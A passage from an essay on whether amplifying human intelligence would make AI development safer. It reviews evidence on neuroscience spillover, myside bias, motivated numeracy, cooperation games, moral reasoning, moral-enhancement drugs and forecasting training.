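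The estimate might be far too low during a halt, because it assumes that companies spend $100–200 billion a year on AI research. If governments stopped most of that research, as Yudkowsky and Soares want, neuroscientists would carry on, since their work has respectable medical aims and doesn't need giant datacentres. Their share of the remaining progress would then be much higher than 3%. Supporters of amplification want to fund brain research during a halt, so regulators would have to watch neuroscience as well as AI companies.

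### Brain research that might favour safety

Some alignment researchers want more of certain kinds of neuroscience. Steven Byrnes of the Astera Institute divides the brain into two parts. The larger, about 96% of the brain's volume by his estimate, includes the cortex and learns almost everything from scratch. The smaller, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, steers that learning with innate drives, such as hunger and the wish for other people's approval. He thinks a company could one day build AI like the larger part and give it whatever goals were convenient. That AI might be as capable as a person but lack the motives that make most people care about one another.

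Byrnes therefore wants scientists to work out how the smaller part produces social feelings before anyone works out how the cortex learns. In 2023 he argued that connectomics would be good for AI safety, partly because maps would help trace the circuits that produce these feelings. The fly maps give this argument some support. Januszewski and Jain explain that researchers can study the mechanisms of courtship and aggression by comparing the male and female maps where they differ. This is a way to find innate social drives in wiring. But a fly's drives are far simpler than guilt or compassion, and the human circuits for such feelings may have no close equivalent in a mouse.

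His argument is strongest if future AI works like a brain. If it continues to develop from language models, engineers might not know where to put a copy of a human drive. Even in brain-like AI, drives that make children kind might have different effects in a system with no body or childhood. But nobody else has a working example of how to make a powerful learner care about other minds, so the research may be worth doing even if it is unlikely to succeed.

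*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, surveys a wider range of possibilities. Its coauthors Zanichelli and Anton Arkhipov also worked on the emulation report, so the two documents are not independent opinions. One proposal is to train AI systems on brain data so that they make fewer mistakes that humans wouldn't. In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues put a model of the first stage of the primate visual cortex in front of image-recognition networks, which made the networks harder to fool with tiny, deliberate changes to a picture. A system that is harder to fool is safer, but also more useful to anyone who wants to deploy it, including an army.

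Another proposal is to apply neuroscientists' methods to AI. Neuroscientists have long experience of recording from cells, switching some of them off and working out what the rest are doing. In an artificial network, researchers can record every unit as often as they like. This may be the safest transfer from neuroscience to AI, because it helps people check a model's thinking without making the model work more like a brain.

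### Which research carries the most risk

Research on how the cortex learns has the most spillover into AI, because developers could turn a general learning rule directly into software. The work on the elephantnose fish is an early example, though a fish's hindbrain is far removed from human reasoning. Researchers who want to emulate a brain can't avoid studying learning, since a copy that cannot learn is not much use. Eckersley and Sandberg's preference for open research also looks more doubtful here, because secure computers could protect an emulated person from theft but could not keep a learning rule secret once it was published.

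Wiring maps carry less risk by themselves. Researchers have had one of the worm C. elegans for 40 years, and it hasn't led to better AI. The risk would grow once researchers could work out from a map how a brain computes, which is one of the main goals that Zanichelli and colleagues set for the field. A funder who accepted Byrnes's argument could support work on the hypothalamus and brainstem first and detailed study of the cortex later.

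The other routes to amplification are less likely than emulation to speed up AI. Implants produce recordings that might interest AI developers, but patients need those recordings only to decode movement or speech. Drug trials reveal little about how the brain computes. Polygenic scores reveal even less, because a list of genetic variants doesn't include an algorithm for thinking that a computer could run.

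## Whether more intelligent people judge and cooperate better

Every route to amplification aims to raise cognitive ability, so people who expect it to make AI safer are assuming that better judgement will follow. They may expect more intelligent people to reason with less bias, cooperate more, or notice large risks and act on them. The evidence differs for each, and a person can easily have one of these strengths without the others.

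*HIA and X-risk part 2*, by Benson-Tilsen, compares the danger to a three-year-old suddenly gaining the strength of an adult, which would be a disaster unless the child also gained an adult's self-control, in which case not much would go wrong.

All the research is on people within the present range of ability, and most of it is on students. More intelligent people also tend to have had more schooling and more stable homes, so if they judge better, schooling may be part of the reason. A method that raised only IQ would then improve judgement less than the research suggests, much as polygenic scores predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers.

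### Bias towards one's own side

Myside bias is the tendency to seek and weigh evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013), the psychologists Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak review a series of experiments and conclude that the size of this bias has very little to do with intelligence.

In one experiment, one group of participants read that a certain German car was eight times more likely than a typical family car to kill the people in the other car in a crash, and 78.4% said the United States should ban it. A second group read that the Ford Explorer, an American car, had the same record, which was in fact its real one, and that Germany was considering a ban. Only 51.4% thought Germany should ban it. The gap of 27 percentage points was just as large among participants above the median in intelligence as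 among those below it.

Stanovich and West also looked at 15 beliefs that tend to suit the people who hold them. Smokers, for example, were less likely to accept that second-hand smoke is harmful. The bias was no smaller in the higher-ability half of the sample for any of the 15. Earlier work by David Perkins suggests why. When he asked people about an issue, those with higher ability thought of more arguments, but ability made much less difference to how many arguments they found against their own position.

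However, people with higher ability do better when experimenters tell them to ignore what they know and judge only an argument's logic. For example, this argument is logically valid, though its first premise is absurd: all things that are smoked are good for the health; cigarettes are smoked; therefore cigarettes are good for the health. Stanovich and colleagues infer that intelligence makes people better at setting a belief aside once something has alerted them that they need to, but not much better at noticing the need. According to the British Psychological Society's *What intelligence tests miss*, several other classic errors, such as being swayed by a question's wording or by an irrelevant number, are also quite independent of intelligence when each participant sees only one version of the question.

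Yudkowsky and Soares want researchers who notice when they are rationalising. Researchers judging their own alignment plans are in much the same position as the people judging the car, because nobody warns them that their preferences could bias their judgement. So raising IQ may not supply the quality that Yudkowsky and Soares most want. A laboratory could provide the warning, though, by making researchers argue against their own plans in writing or by paying a second team to criticise those plans. These results suggest that more intelligent people would benefit more from such rules.

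Most of the participants were university students, who vary less in ability than the whole population, and this makes any correlation look smaller. If students vary two-thirds as much as everyone else, a true correlation of 0.30 would show up as about 0.21. This effect would not reduce a real correlation to zero, yet the correlation was zero in several of the experiments. People far more intelligent than anyone today might catch errors of their own that today's most intelligent people miss, but nobody has any evidence for this.

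### Does skill make bias worse?

The legal scholar Dan Kahan suspected something more worrying, that clever people use their skill to defend what their group believes. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults in 2013. Some of them saw the results of an invented trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
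|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

In the table, 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the right answer is that users were more likely to get worse. Finding it means comparing the two proportions. The cream can seem to work because the largest number in the table, 223, is the number of users who got better. Others saw the same table with the column headings swapped, which reversed the right answer.

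The remaining participants saw the same numbers presented as increases or decreases in crime in cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns. Across all versions, 59% of participants chose the wrong answer. Kahan and colleagues also measured numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Among the most numerate tenth, 75% answered the skin cream version correctly, but only 57% answered the gun ban version correctly. Numeracy helped people mainly when the right answer suited their politics, so the most numerate liberals and conservatives disagreed most.

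Kahan and colleagues offer an explanation for why reasonable people defend their group's views. One citizen's opinion about guns has no effect on gun policy, but the citizen can lose friends, trust or work over it. Defending the group's view is therefore sensible for each person but harmful when everyone does it. An engineer at an AI company has similar reasons not to conclude that the company's work is dangerous. If skill did strengthen this tendency, amplification would make people better at defending their group's views, even when those views are wrong.

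The finding has not held up well. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, list one independent team that reproduced it, in Australia, six that did not, and three that got mixed results. Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on Kahan's site, questioned whether one of the earliest failed attempts was a convincing replication, and the original researchers had objected that some failed attempts used small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro and colleagues therefore checked with one of the original researchers that their panel would be representative enough. They recruited 2,355 Americans, twice as many as in the original study, and gave each of them the same numbers about one of five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes.

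People were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, but numeracy helped as much with unwelcome answers as with welcome ones. On gun control, the original topic, people in the less numerate half were 19 points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited their politics, compared with only 2 points in the more numerate half, though this difference between the halves could be due to chance.

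Other experiments had broadly similar results. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues, in *Motivated numeracy and active reasoning in a Western European sample*, reproduced part of Kahan's effect among 746 people but found no extra polarisation among the most numerate. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* reports that numerate Americans were more accurate whether or not the right answer confirmed their views. In *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, more numerate people were better at distinguishing the results of two invented climate studies, but it was unclear from the data whether they were less biased towards the conclusion they preferred.

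So Kahan's worst case is probably wrong, and skill doesn't usually increase bias, but it doesn't reliably remove it either. In the largest of these experiments, the 9-point lean was about as big among skilled people as among unskilled ones, though the skilled were right more often. This is fairly good news for amplification wherever a capable person can work out the right answer from the evidence. There is no such table of results for whether a future AI will turn on its makers, so on that question a bias that persists in capable people could decide what people believe.

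### Cooperation when the game repeats

Economists study cooperation with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used these payoffs, in points that they converted into money:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
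|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 48 | 12 |
| You defect | 50 | 25 |

A player earns more in a given round by defecting, whatever the partner does, but two players each earn more if both cooperate (48) than if both defect (25).

The experiments involved 792 students at the University of Warwick, and some used games other than the prisoner's dilemma. The students took tests, including a standard reasoning test made of visual patterns, and came back two days later to play. In some sessions, Proto and colleagues had sorted them by score so that high scorers and low scorers played separately. Nobody told the players this, and only one or two of the roughly 100 asked later had guessed it. After each round of the prisoner's dilemma, there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another. Otherwise, each player got a new partner.

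High and low scorers cooperated at similar rates in the first five matches. Cooperation then rose to between 80% and 90% among the high scorers but stayed at about 40% among the low scorers.

The low scorers stood out by defecting more often straight after a round in which both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 extra points but lost them a profitable arrangement. Proto and colleagues compare this to a lapse in which people can state a rule but fail to apply it. The high scorers were not nicer. When asked whether cooperating felt right or made them feel good, they gave the same reasons as the low scorers, and they punished defecting partners at least as often as the low scorers did. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes trust and altruism, also raised cooperation, but only for a while.

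When people weren't sorted by score, cooperation rose over time among both high and low scorers. A low scorer in a mixed group earned about 3 points more per round than one grouped with other low scorers. This supports Benson-Tilsen's hope that a person's extra intelligence benefits the people around them.

The economist Garett Jones found a similar pattern in *Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (2008), which used repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, a college entrance test. These are averages for whole universities, and selective universities differ from others in wealth, teaching and whom they admit. Proto and colleagues avoided most of that problem by sorting students within one university. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel found that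 a pair's average reasoning score helped predict whether the two players cooperated, and that high scorers were more likely to return a partner's cooperation in the second round.

In the 2013 debate, one participant took the link between IQ and cooperation as a sign that more intelligent people would prefer to build an AI that is friendly to everyone. The experiments don't support that inference. The high scorers cooperated because they gained from it, and the games had only two players, so no third party could gain or lose. If a company's staff cooperate very well with one another, they may just build dangerous AI sooner.

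#### When there may be no next round

The high scorers' advantage came from seeing that a small gain now would cost them more later. How much more depends on how long the game is likely to last. Suppose your partner cooperates until you defect, then defects for the rest of the match. If δ is the chance of another round, a match lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average, so cooperating throughout earns

48 / (1 − δ)

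while defecting at once earns 50 in the first round and 25 in every later one:

50 + 25δ / (1 − δ)

| Chance of another round | Average length | Cooperate throughout | Defect at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 4 rounds | 192 | 125 |
| 50% | 2 rounds | 96 | 75 |
| 0% | 1 round | 48 | 50 |

In a prisoner's dilemma with no next round, defecting is the better choice, and thinking harder only confirms this. Proto and colleagues didn't test that case, but they ran sessions with a 50% chance of continuing after each round. Cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session of high scorers, even though cooperating is still better according to the formula. A player who cooperates with a partner who then defects has little time to recover the loss.

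A race to build superintelligence might resemble the bottom row. If the first developer to succeed gains a permanent advantage, or if a mistake kills everyone, nobody can punish whoever broke the agreement. The years before that look more like the top row. Companies and governments repeatedly release models, share or hide test results, and allow or refuse inspections, and each can respond to what the others did last time. Smarter negotiators might do well in those years, which is a reason to reach agreements and set up inspections early, while a breach would still be survivable.

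The prisoner's dilemma may also be the wrong model. Benson-Tilsen describes long-term cooperation in society as a stag hunt, where everyone does best by hunting the stag together but anyone who hunts it alone gets nothing, so it makes sense to cooperate only if you trust the others to join in. Proto and colleagues also tested a stag hunt, and both groups quickly learned to cooperate and kept cooperating. If most AI developers would willingly slow down if their rivals did, trust and verification would matter more than intelligence, and amplification would add little.

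The gap in intelligence between amplified people and everyone else could itself damage trust. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell because abler players put less trust in less able partners. In another game, where two players have to agree on whose favourite outcome to choose, abler players tried to force their own preference when the payoffs of the two outcomes differed little, and gave way when they differed more. The gaps in ability in that experiment were ordinary, whereas the gap between an amplified negotiator and an ordinary minister would be much wider, and both would probably know about it.

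### Moral reasoning and moral conduct

Psychologists measure moral reasoning by giving people dilemmas and scoring the reasons behind their answers. Someone who refuses to steal for fear of prison scores lower than someone who appeals to rights or fair rules. Intelligence helps people score well. In 1995, Cheryl Sanders, David Lubinski and Camilla Benbow found that intellectually gifted adolescents did better than adolescents in general on the most widely used test of this kind. But they found that scores mostly overlapped with verbal ability, so a high score may show only that a person handles complicated arguments well.

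In 1980 the psychologist Augusto Blasi reviewed 75 studies of reasoning and conduct and found a positive relationship in 57 of them, though usually a modest one. People with higher test scores are also less likely to have criminal convictions, perhaps partly because the police catch them less often.

The best evidence on people who are exceptionally good at moral reasoning comes from the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust, who compared professors of ethics with other professors. In a survey published in 2014, 60% of the ethicists said that regularly eating the meat of mammals is morally bad, compared with 19% of professors outside philosophy. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten such meat at their last evening meal, compared with 45% of the professors outside philosophy. On average, the ethicists were also no more likely than other professors to vote, answer students' emails or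 keep in touch with their mothers.

Professors of ethics chose their subject, so we don't know how they would have behaved in another field. Eating meat is also a smaller matter than risking human extinction. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that people who can explain why something is wrong will stop doing it. Supporters of amplification argue that wisdom is partly a difficult cognitive task, and they are probably right about the part that involves working out what to do.

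### Eleven million clever people

The most direct attack on the idea that clever people handle large risks well appeared in the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2*. The commenter reasons as follows:

1. Millions of people have an IQ above 145.
2. Ten years ago, one could say that they had never thought about the danger from AI.
3. By now the warnings are everywhere, and still almost none of these people are trying to do anything about it.
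4. So strategic competence, meaning the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly, must depend surprisingly little on intelligence.
5. Amplification would therefore not fix what humanity lacks most, and it could easily create more and harder strategic problems.

The commenter also cites how long it took anyone to write down very obvious strategic arguments, and how late people began debating whether to make AI or humans smarter first.

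The fourth step is weaker than it looks, because even if only a tiny share of a group works on AI safety, that share can be much larger than the share of everyone else who does. Suppose that 3,000 people work on AI safety, that a tenth of them have an IQ above 145, and that 5 million people worldwide have an IQ that high. Then about 1 in 17,000 people above 145 work on AI safety, compared with about 1 in 3 million of everyone else. On these invented but modest assumptions, people above 145 are nearly 180 times as likely to work on AI safety.

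However, that comparison overstates the case for intelligence, because technical jobs select for ability whatever their purpose. People with IQs above 145 are surely just as over-represented among those who make AI more powerful. The more relevant evidence is how people choose when they could work on either safety or capabilities. Many more of them work on capabilities, so the commenter has a good point.

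The argument also assumes that the danger is as great as the commenter thinks. Many able people have heard the warnings and concluded that the risk is small or distant. If they are right, not working on AI safety is not a sign of incompetence. Others are children, are retired, or have trained for something else, and AI safety organisations have a limited number of posts.

#### What if competence needs intelligence and something else?

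A commenter replying in the same discussion agrees that strategic competence is rare, and compares it with wisdom, empathy, philosophical depth and the ability to organise large groups. In the commenter's view, all of these require high intelligence together with other traits that nobody has identified. More IQ still helps people who have those traits a lot. People who lack them can use intelligence as a substitute, but only inefficiently and with the right ideas to draw on. For example, someone with no gift for empathy can come to understand another person by being clever and working very hard at it.

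Suppose the unknown traits occur in 1 person in 1,000, regardless of IQ. By the bell-curve figure, 11 million people have IQs above 145, and about 11,000 of them would have the traits. If everyone gained 15 IQ points, about 180 million people would be above 145, and about 180,000 of them would have the traits.

That is 16 times as many strategically competent geniuses, but also 16 times as many geniuses without the traits, so the ratio would still be 1 to 999. The increase could be decisive if solving the problem takes a certain number of competent people, but not if the two groups are in a race. Amplification would improve the ratio only if it also raised the other traits, or if people found a way to teach them.

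Forecasting contests offer a partial test, because they identify people with unusually good judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked superforecasters, who have outstanding records in such contests and tend to score well on reasoning tests, how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 0.38%, while that of AI experts was 3%. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but both groups also answered questions with earlier deadlines. On average, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. The superforecasters' good calibration on elections and wars had not carried over to AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares need amplified researchers to make that kind of transfer.

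### What AI researchers believe, and what they do

AI researchers are the best available test of whether intelligent people who understand the technology see its danger, and many of them do. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median estimate was 5%. About 70% wanted the field to give safety research more priority.

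Only 15% of the people Grace and colleagues invited took part. Those who find the subject important may have been more willing to answer, which would exaggerate concern. But people who think the work is intolerably dangerous may have left the field or never joined it, which would understate it.

Knowledge of the arguments seems to matter as well as ability. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, published in 2025, found that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that gaining resources and avoiding being switched off would be useful to AI systems with very different goals. The least worried experts tended to be the least familiar with such ideas. This is a problem for the commenter's third step, since the warnings may have reached people without the reasoning behind them. It is also a problem for anyone who expects intelligence alone to be enough, because most of these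 experts had never heard of an idea they could have understood in a few minutes.

Concern about AI's dangers has changed the field's public statements much more than its work. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory estimated that about 2% of AI research papers were about safety. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, and all three companies continued to build more powerful systems. Their decision to continue can be read as hypocrisy or as sincere fear of more careless rivals, but on either reading they did not continue because they failed to understand the danger.

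The July 2026 letter from AI company employees is the strongest evidence that able insiders will act on their concerns. The signatories took a risk by signing publicly, and they asked for limits on their own industry. But they are a self-selected minority of the many thousands of people the companies employ, so the letter is weak evidence about the colleagues who didn't sign. The signatories also asked only for tools to control the pace of AI development and did not commit to stopping work.

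The signatories' request fits the experiments on cooperation better than the theory that clever people cannot see large risks. An engineer who resigns alone changes almost nothing, because the company can hire someone else and its rivals carry on. An international system that lets each side check the others would turn a single gamble into something closer to a repeated game. So a good number of very able people have recognised both the problem and their inability to solve it individually.

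More intelligence would help people cooperate only if a lack of ideas is what stops them. *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that power comes less from clever scheming than from having the authority and trust to get many people to work together. It gives the example of Donald Trump, who is powerful because hundreds of millions of people regard the government he leads as legitimate. Amplified engineers might design a better treaty, but they would still have to persuade governments to sign it, and those governments would have no obligation to defer to them.

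## Whether morality and rationality can be improved alongside intelligence

If higher intelligence does little by itself to reduce bias or improve conduct, people could try to improve reasoning and conduct directly. Moral enhancement means deliberately improving people's moral motives or judgement. Parents and teachers have long tried to do this, but since 2008 philosophers have debated doing it with drugs, genetics or brain stimulation. Separately, psychologists have tested short courses that teach people to reason with less bias and forecast more accurately.

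### Why cleverer people might need better morals

Persson and Savulescu set out their warning about cognitive enhancement in a 2008 paper. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes their argument in order to attack it. It has five claims:

1. It is much easier to do great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. As science advances, small groups and even single people become able to harm millions, and cognitive enhancement would speed this up.
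3. In a population as large as Earth's, a few of those people will be wicked enough to do it, unless moral enhancement is very widespread.
4. Nobody can yet improve people's morals on that scale, and nobody is likely to manage it soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the harm until people find and use an effective moral enhancer.

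They added that if anyone ever developed a safe and effective moral enhancer, its use should be compulsory.

Much of the dispute concerns the first claim. In *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu observe that almost any driver could kill several people by ploughing into a crowd, but few will ever get the chance to save that many. Harris answers with the example of Jasper Schuringa, a passenger who in December 2009 overpowered a man trying to blow up an airliner with 290 people on board. Persson and Savulescu reply that such a chance arises only when someone else has already created the threat. They compare a life to a house of cards, which stays up only if nearly all the cards remain in place, so removing one can bring it down.

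Benson-Tilsen also thinks harm is easier, but he draws the opposite conclusion, that extra intelligence should help most with the harder task of doing good. Who is right depends on how much ability the harm requires. If ordinary people can already do it, making people smarter adds few new dangers and some new defences. If it takes an IQ above 145, raising everyone by 15 points would multiply the number of people capable of it by about 16, on the bell-curve figures given earlier. Moral enhancement would then have to turn 15 out of every 16 would-be attackers away from violence to keep the danger at its original level.

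#### Replies about science and freedom

In *The perils of failing to enhance* (2010), Fenton pointed out that finding a moral enhancer would take a great deal of science. Slowing cognitive enhancement would therefore delay the moral enhancer as well as the danger it is meant to counter. Harris adds that each year of delay means deaths that faster medical research might have prevented.

Persson and Savulescu compared scientific progress to a lottery with a 1% chance of losing everything and a 2% chance of a small prize, and said it would be "almost crazy" to enter. Fenton replied that the prize looks small only to people who already live well. It could be very large for people facing disease or crop failure, and smarter scientists might also prevent some catastrophes, such as runaway climate change. Persson and Savulescu answered that even a very slight risk of a major catastrophe deserves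 special weight.

Persson and Savulescu also deny that they ever wanted to put cognitive enhancement on hold. They ask why people can't have both, with cognitive enhancement speeding up research and some of that research going towards moral enhancers. This answers Fenton, but it gives up most of the protection their 2008 argument seemed to provide, because nothing ensures that the moral enhancer arrives first if both kinds of research run at once.

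Harris's deeper objection is that freedom lies in the gap between knowing the good and doing it, and that there is no virtue in doing good when you have no choice. Persson and Savulescu reply that if freedom is compatible with causes fully determining our choices, an enhancer that makes us do what we think is right more often doesn't reduce our freedom. If we are free only because nothing fully determines our choices, no enhancer can fully determine them either. In both cases, they argue, enhanced people would act for the same reasons as the most moral people do now.

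The dilemma counters the claim that a drug would turn people into robots. It is a weaker reply to Sparrow's political worry, in *Better living through chemistry*, that whoever decides what counts as moral and administers the treatment holds power over the people who receive it. Someone who takes a drug to keep their own resolutions is in a very different position from someone whose government requires it.

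Harris also argues that reasoning is the best means of moral improvement. Racists, for example, usually hold false beliefs about other groups, which education can correct. Persson and Savulescu agree that education helps, but say that knowing what is right doesn't always make people do it. In a later reply, *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason* (2016), they argue that stronger sympathy would not bypass reasoning, because people feel sympathy in response to reasons, such as someone's suffering.

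One figure that Persson and Savulescu quote supports Harris more than it supports them. The psychologist Steven Pinker calculated that wars in the twentieth century would have killed two billion people, not 100 million, if they had been as deadly as wars in a typical tribal society. If that is roughly right, the risk of dying in war fell, without any biomedical help, by a factor of about 20. Persson and Savulescu answer that weapons have improved so much that a single outbreak of violence could now end life on Earth.

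### Bad motives or bad judgement?

Harris's most relevant objection for AI is that incompetence can cause catastrophe as easily as wickedness can. He cites the astronomer Martin Rees's remark that a global village will have its global village idiots. Persson and Savulescu accept this, and say they focused on wickedness because they were arguing for moral enhancement.

Hardly anyone building AI wants to kill people. Some developers expect AI to cure diseases, and making them more altruistic might only make them work faster. Others think the risk is serious but continue for money or to keep up with rivals, and a stronger sense of justice might stop them from imposing that risk on people who never agreed to it. Moral enhancement would therefore help with developers who already see the danger, but those who underestimate it would need better judgement.

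Benson-Tilsen's picture of people who are "more capable but not wiser", like a three-year-old with an adult's strength, combines these problems. He replies that wisdom is a cognitive skill too. But the child lacks self-control, and *HIA and X-risk part 2* defines intelligence in a way that leaves out the traits closest to it, emotional regulation and conscientiousness. So even if amplification did make people wiser, it might not give them more self-control.

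*On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) argues that the two kinds of enhancement can't be separated cleanly, because a person who flourishes intellectually must already have certain moral goods. That seems true of a well-rounded thinker, but much less clearly true of someone whose parents chose an embryo for its predicted score on reasoning tests. A commenter on *HIA and X-risk part 2* suggests that wisdom is easier to teach than other forms of intelligence but harder to raise with drugs or genes.

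### Drugs that change moral choices

The best-known candidate is oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and social bonding. In 2005, Michael Kosfeld and colleagues gave it to volunteers as a nasal spray before a game with real money. *Oxytocin-Trust Link in Oxytocin-Sensitive Participants and Those Without Autistic Traits* describes the game, in which an investor chooses how much money to send to a partner, the experimenter triples it, and the partner decides how much to return. Of the 29 investors given oxytocin, 13 sent the maximum amount, compared with 6 of the 29 given a placebo.

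According to *Oxytocin—a social peptide?*, a 2015 review counted six failures to replicate the result. A member of the original team then helped register the plan for a large new trial in advance, whose 2020 report concluded that nobody could still endorse the simple claim that oxytocin increases trust. *Failed Replication of Oxytocin Effects on Trust* (Lane, Mikolajczak and colleagues, 2015) describes two failed attempts to reproduce another famous result, in which oxytocin made people more willing to leave an envelope of confidential information open. The data rule out a large effect but not a small one.

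Two later trials of oxytocin had conflicting results. *Oxytocin, but not vasopressin, decreases willingness to harm others* reports that, among 180 adults, oxytocin increased guilt and shame about deliberate harm and made people less willing to approve of harming someone for a greater good. But in *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference*, a study of 46 people, those who took oxytocin chose options that caused more pain overall. This inconsistency makes oxytocin a poor basis for a safety policy.

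The evidence for serotonin drugs is more promising, though it covers only single doses. In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues gave 89 healthy volunteers either a placebo or 30 milligrams of citalopram, an antidepressant that raises serotonin activity. They first adjusted an electric shock until each volunteer found it mildly painful. The volunteers then made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. The money was always for the volunteer, but the shocks were sometimes for an anonymous stranger. At the end, a computer picked one choice and the researchers carried it out.

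Leaving aside an adjustment for the fact that losses hurt more than gains please, the researchers modelled the value of taking the extra money as

value = (1 − κ) × extra money − κ × extra shocks

where κ measures how much a person dislikes causing harm. Someone with κ = 0 would accept any number of shocks for a profit. A person is undecided when the value is zero, which happens when each shock earns κ / (1 − κ) in money. That ratio is the price the person puts on a shock.

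On placebo, the average price was 44p for a shock to the stranger and 35p for a shock to oneself. On citalopram, the prices were 73p and 60p, and volunteers delivered about 35 fewer shocks to the stranger over the experiment. Measured in κ, the difference for shocks to others was a little under half a standard deviation, more than the average effect of any drug on cognition in healthy people. But citalopram raised the price of shocks to the volunteers themselves by about as much, so it may have made them more cautious about pain in general rather than kinder.

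In a companion experiment, 86 volunteers took either a placebo or levodopa, which raises dopamine. Those on levodopa gave the stranger about ten more shocks, and no longer put a higher price on the stranger's pain than on their own. Methylphenidate (Ritalin) also raises dopamine but acts differently in the brain, so it may not have the same moral effect. Researchers could easily test it with the same shock experiment.

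Some philosophers doubt that a greater aversion to harm is an improvement. *Normal Human Variation* discusses an objection from Harris and Sarah Chan, who ask whether Schuringa would have tackled the bomber on his flight if he had been averse to harming people. The reply is that the other passengers stayed in their seats because they were afraid, and that none of them thought tackling the bomber would be wrong. The objection still partly applies to AI, because governments might have to close laboratories and imprison people who break a ban.

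Other drugs have had less effect. *Modulation of Social Cognition via Hallucinogens and “Entactogens”* reports that neither MDMA (ecstasy) nor psilocybin, the active ingredient of magic mushrooms, changed decisions in moral dilemmas. In one study, MDMA made people more generous to friends but not to strangers, a change that would not help someone weigh risks to all of humanity. *Moral Enhancement Using Non-invasive Brain Stimulation* predicts that stimulation will shift some moral decisions but not others.

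Sparrow notes in *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* that people have known that chemicals change behaviour since they discovered psychedelic mushrooms and fermentation, and that there is little data on whether healthy people could safely take modern drugs for years. All the drug trials described here measured behaviour in a laboratory within hours of a dose, and no trial has shown that a drug makes healthy people behave better at work over months. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* proposes a more modest use, in which volunteers would combine their own moral reflection with psychedelics, virtual reality or an AI that asks probing questions.

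### Training that improves judgement

Courses in reasoning have a stronger record, although early attempts to reduce people's biases mostly failed. In 2015, Carey Morewedge and colleagues published two experiments in which people either played a computer game or watched a video about common errors. One experiment covered confirmation bias, which is closely related to myside bias, and the other covered anchoring, which is being swayed by an irrelevant number. The game, which gave players practice and personal feedback, reduced bias by at least 32% immediately afterwards and by at least 24% two to three months later. The video reduced it by about 19% at both times.

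These figures come from tests written to detect the same biases the course had just explained, so people might do well on them without reasoning better elsewhere. In 2019, Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge checked this with 290 graduate students, some of whom took the training before working on a business case and others afterwards. The students didn't know that the case, based on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, was connected to the training. Those trained beforehand were less likely to choose the option that fitted their first hypothesis despite the evidence against it.

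The largest test of judgement was a series of forecasting tournaments that an American intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers put probabilities on hundreds of questions about world events, such as whether a government would fall by a certain date. The organisers scored them with the Brier score:

score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25.

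Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers in a forecasting tournament to a course lasting less than an hour. It taught them to start from how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates, and watch for common biases. In 2016, Welton Chang and colleagues reported that trained forecasters had scored 6% to 11% better than untrained ones in each of the tournament's four years. The benefit of a single course lasted the whole tournament year, about nine months.

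An 8% improvement would lower a score of 0.20 to 0.184. For a well-calibrated forecaster who gives the same probability every time, that is like going from being right 72% of the time to 76%. The gain is modest but remarkable for an hour's work. The researchers also found that cognitive ability and training contributed largely independently to accuracy, which is a good sign for amplification because it suggests that smarter people would still benefit from the course.

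Forecasting training is less certain to help with AI. Tournament questions had answers within months, so forecasters could learn from their mistakes. The superforecasters, who had the best records in these tournaments, still underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Even so, training could make amplified researchers more honest about what they don't know, and it costs so little that any plan for amplification could include it from the start.

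### Four ways to combine them

The main options differ in who would make the decisions and in how much new science they need.

| Option | Who would choose | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Moral improvement first | Governments, probably for everyone | A moral enhancer that works on nearly everyone |
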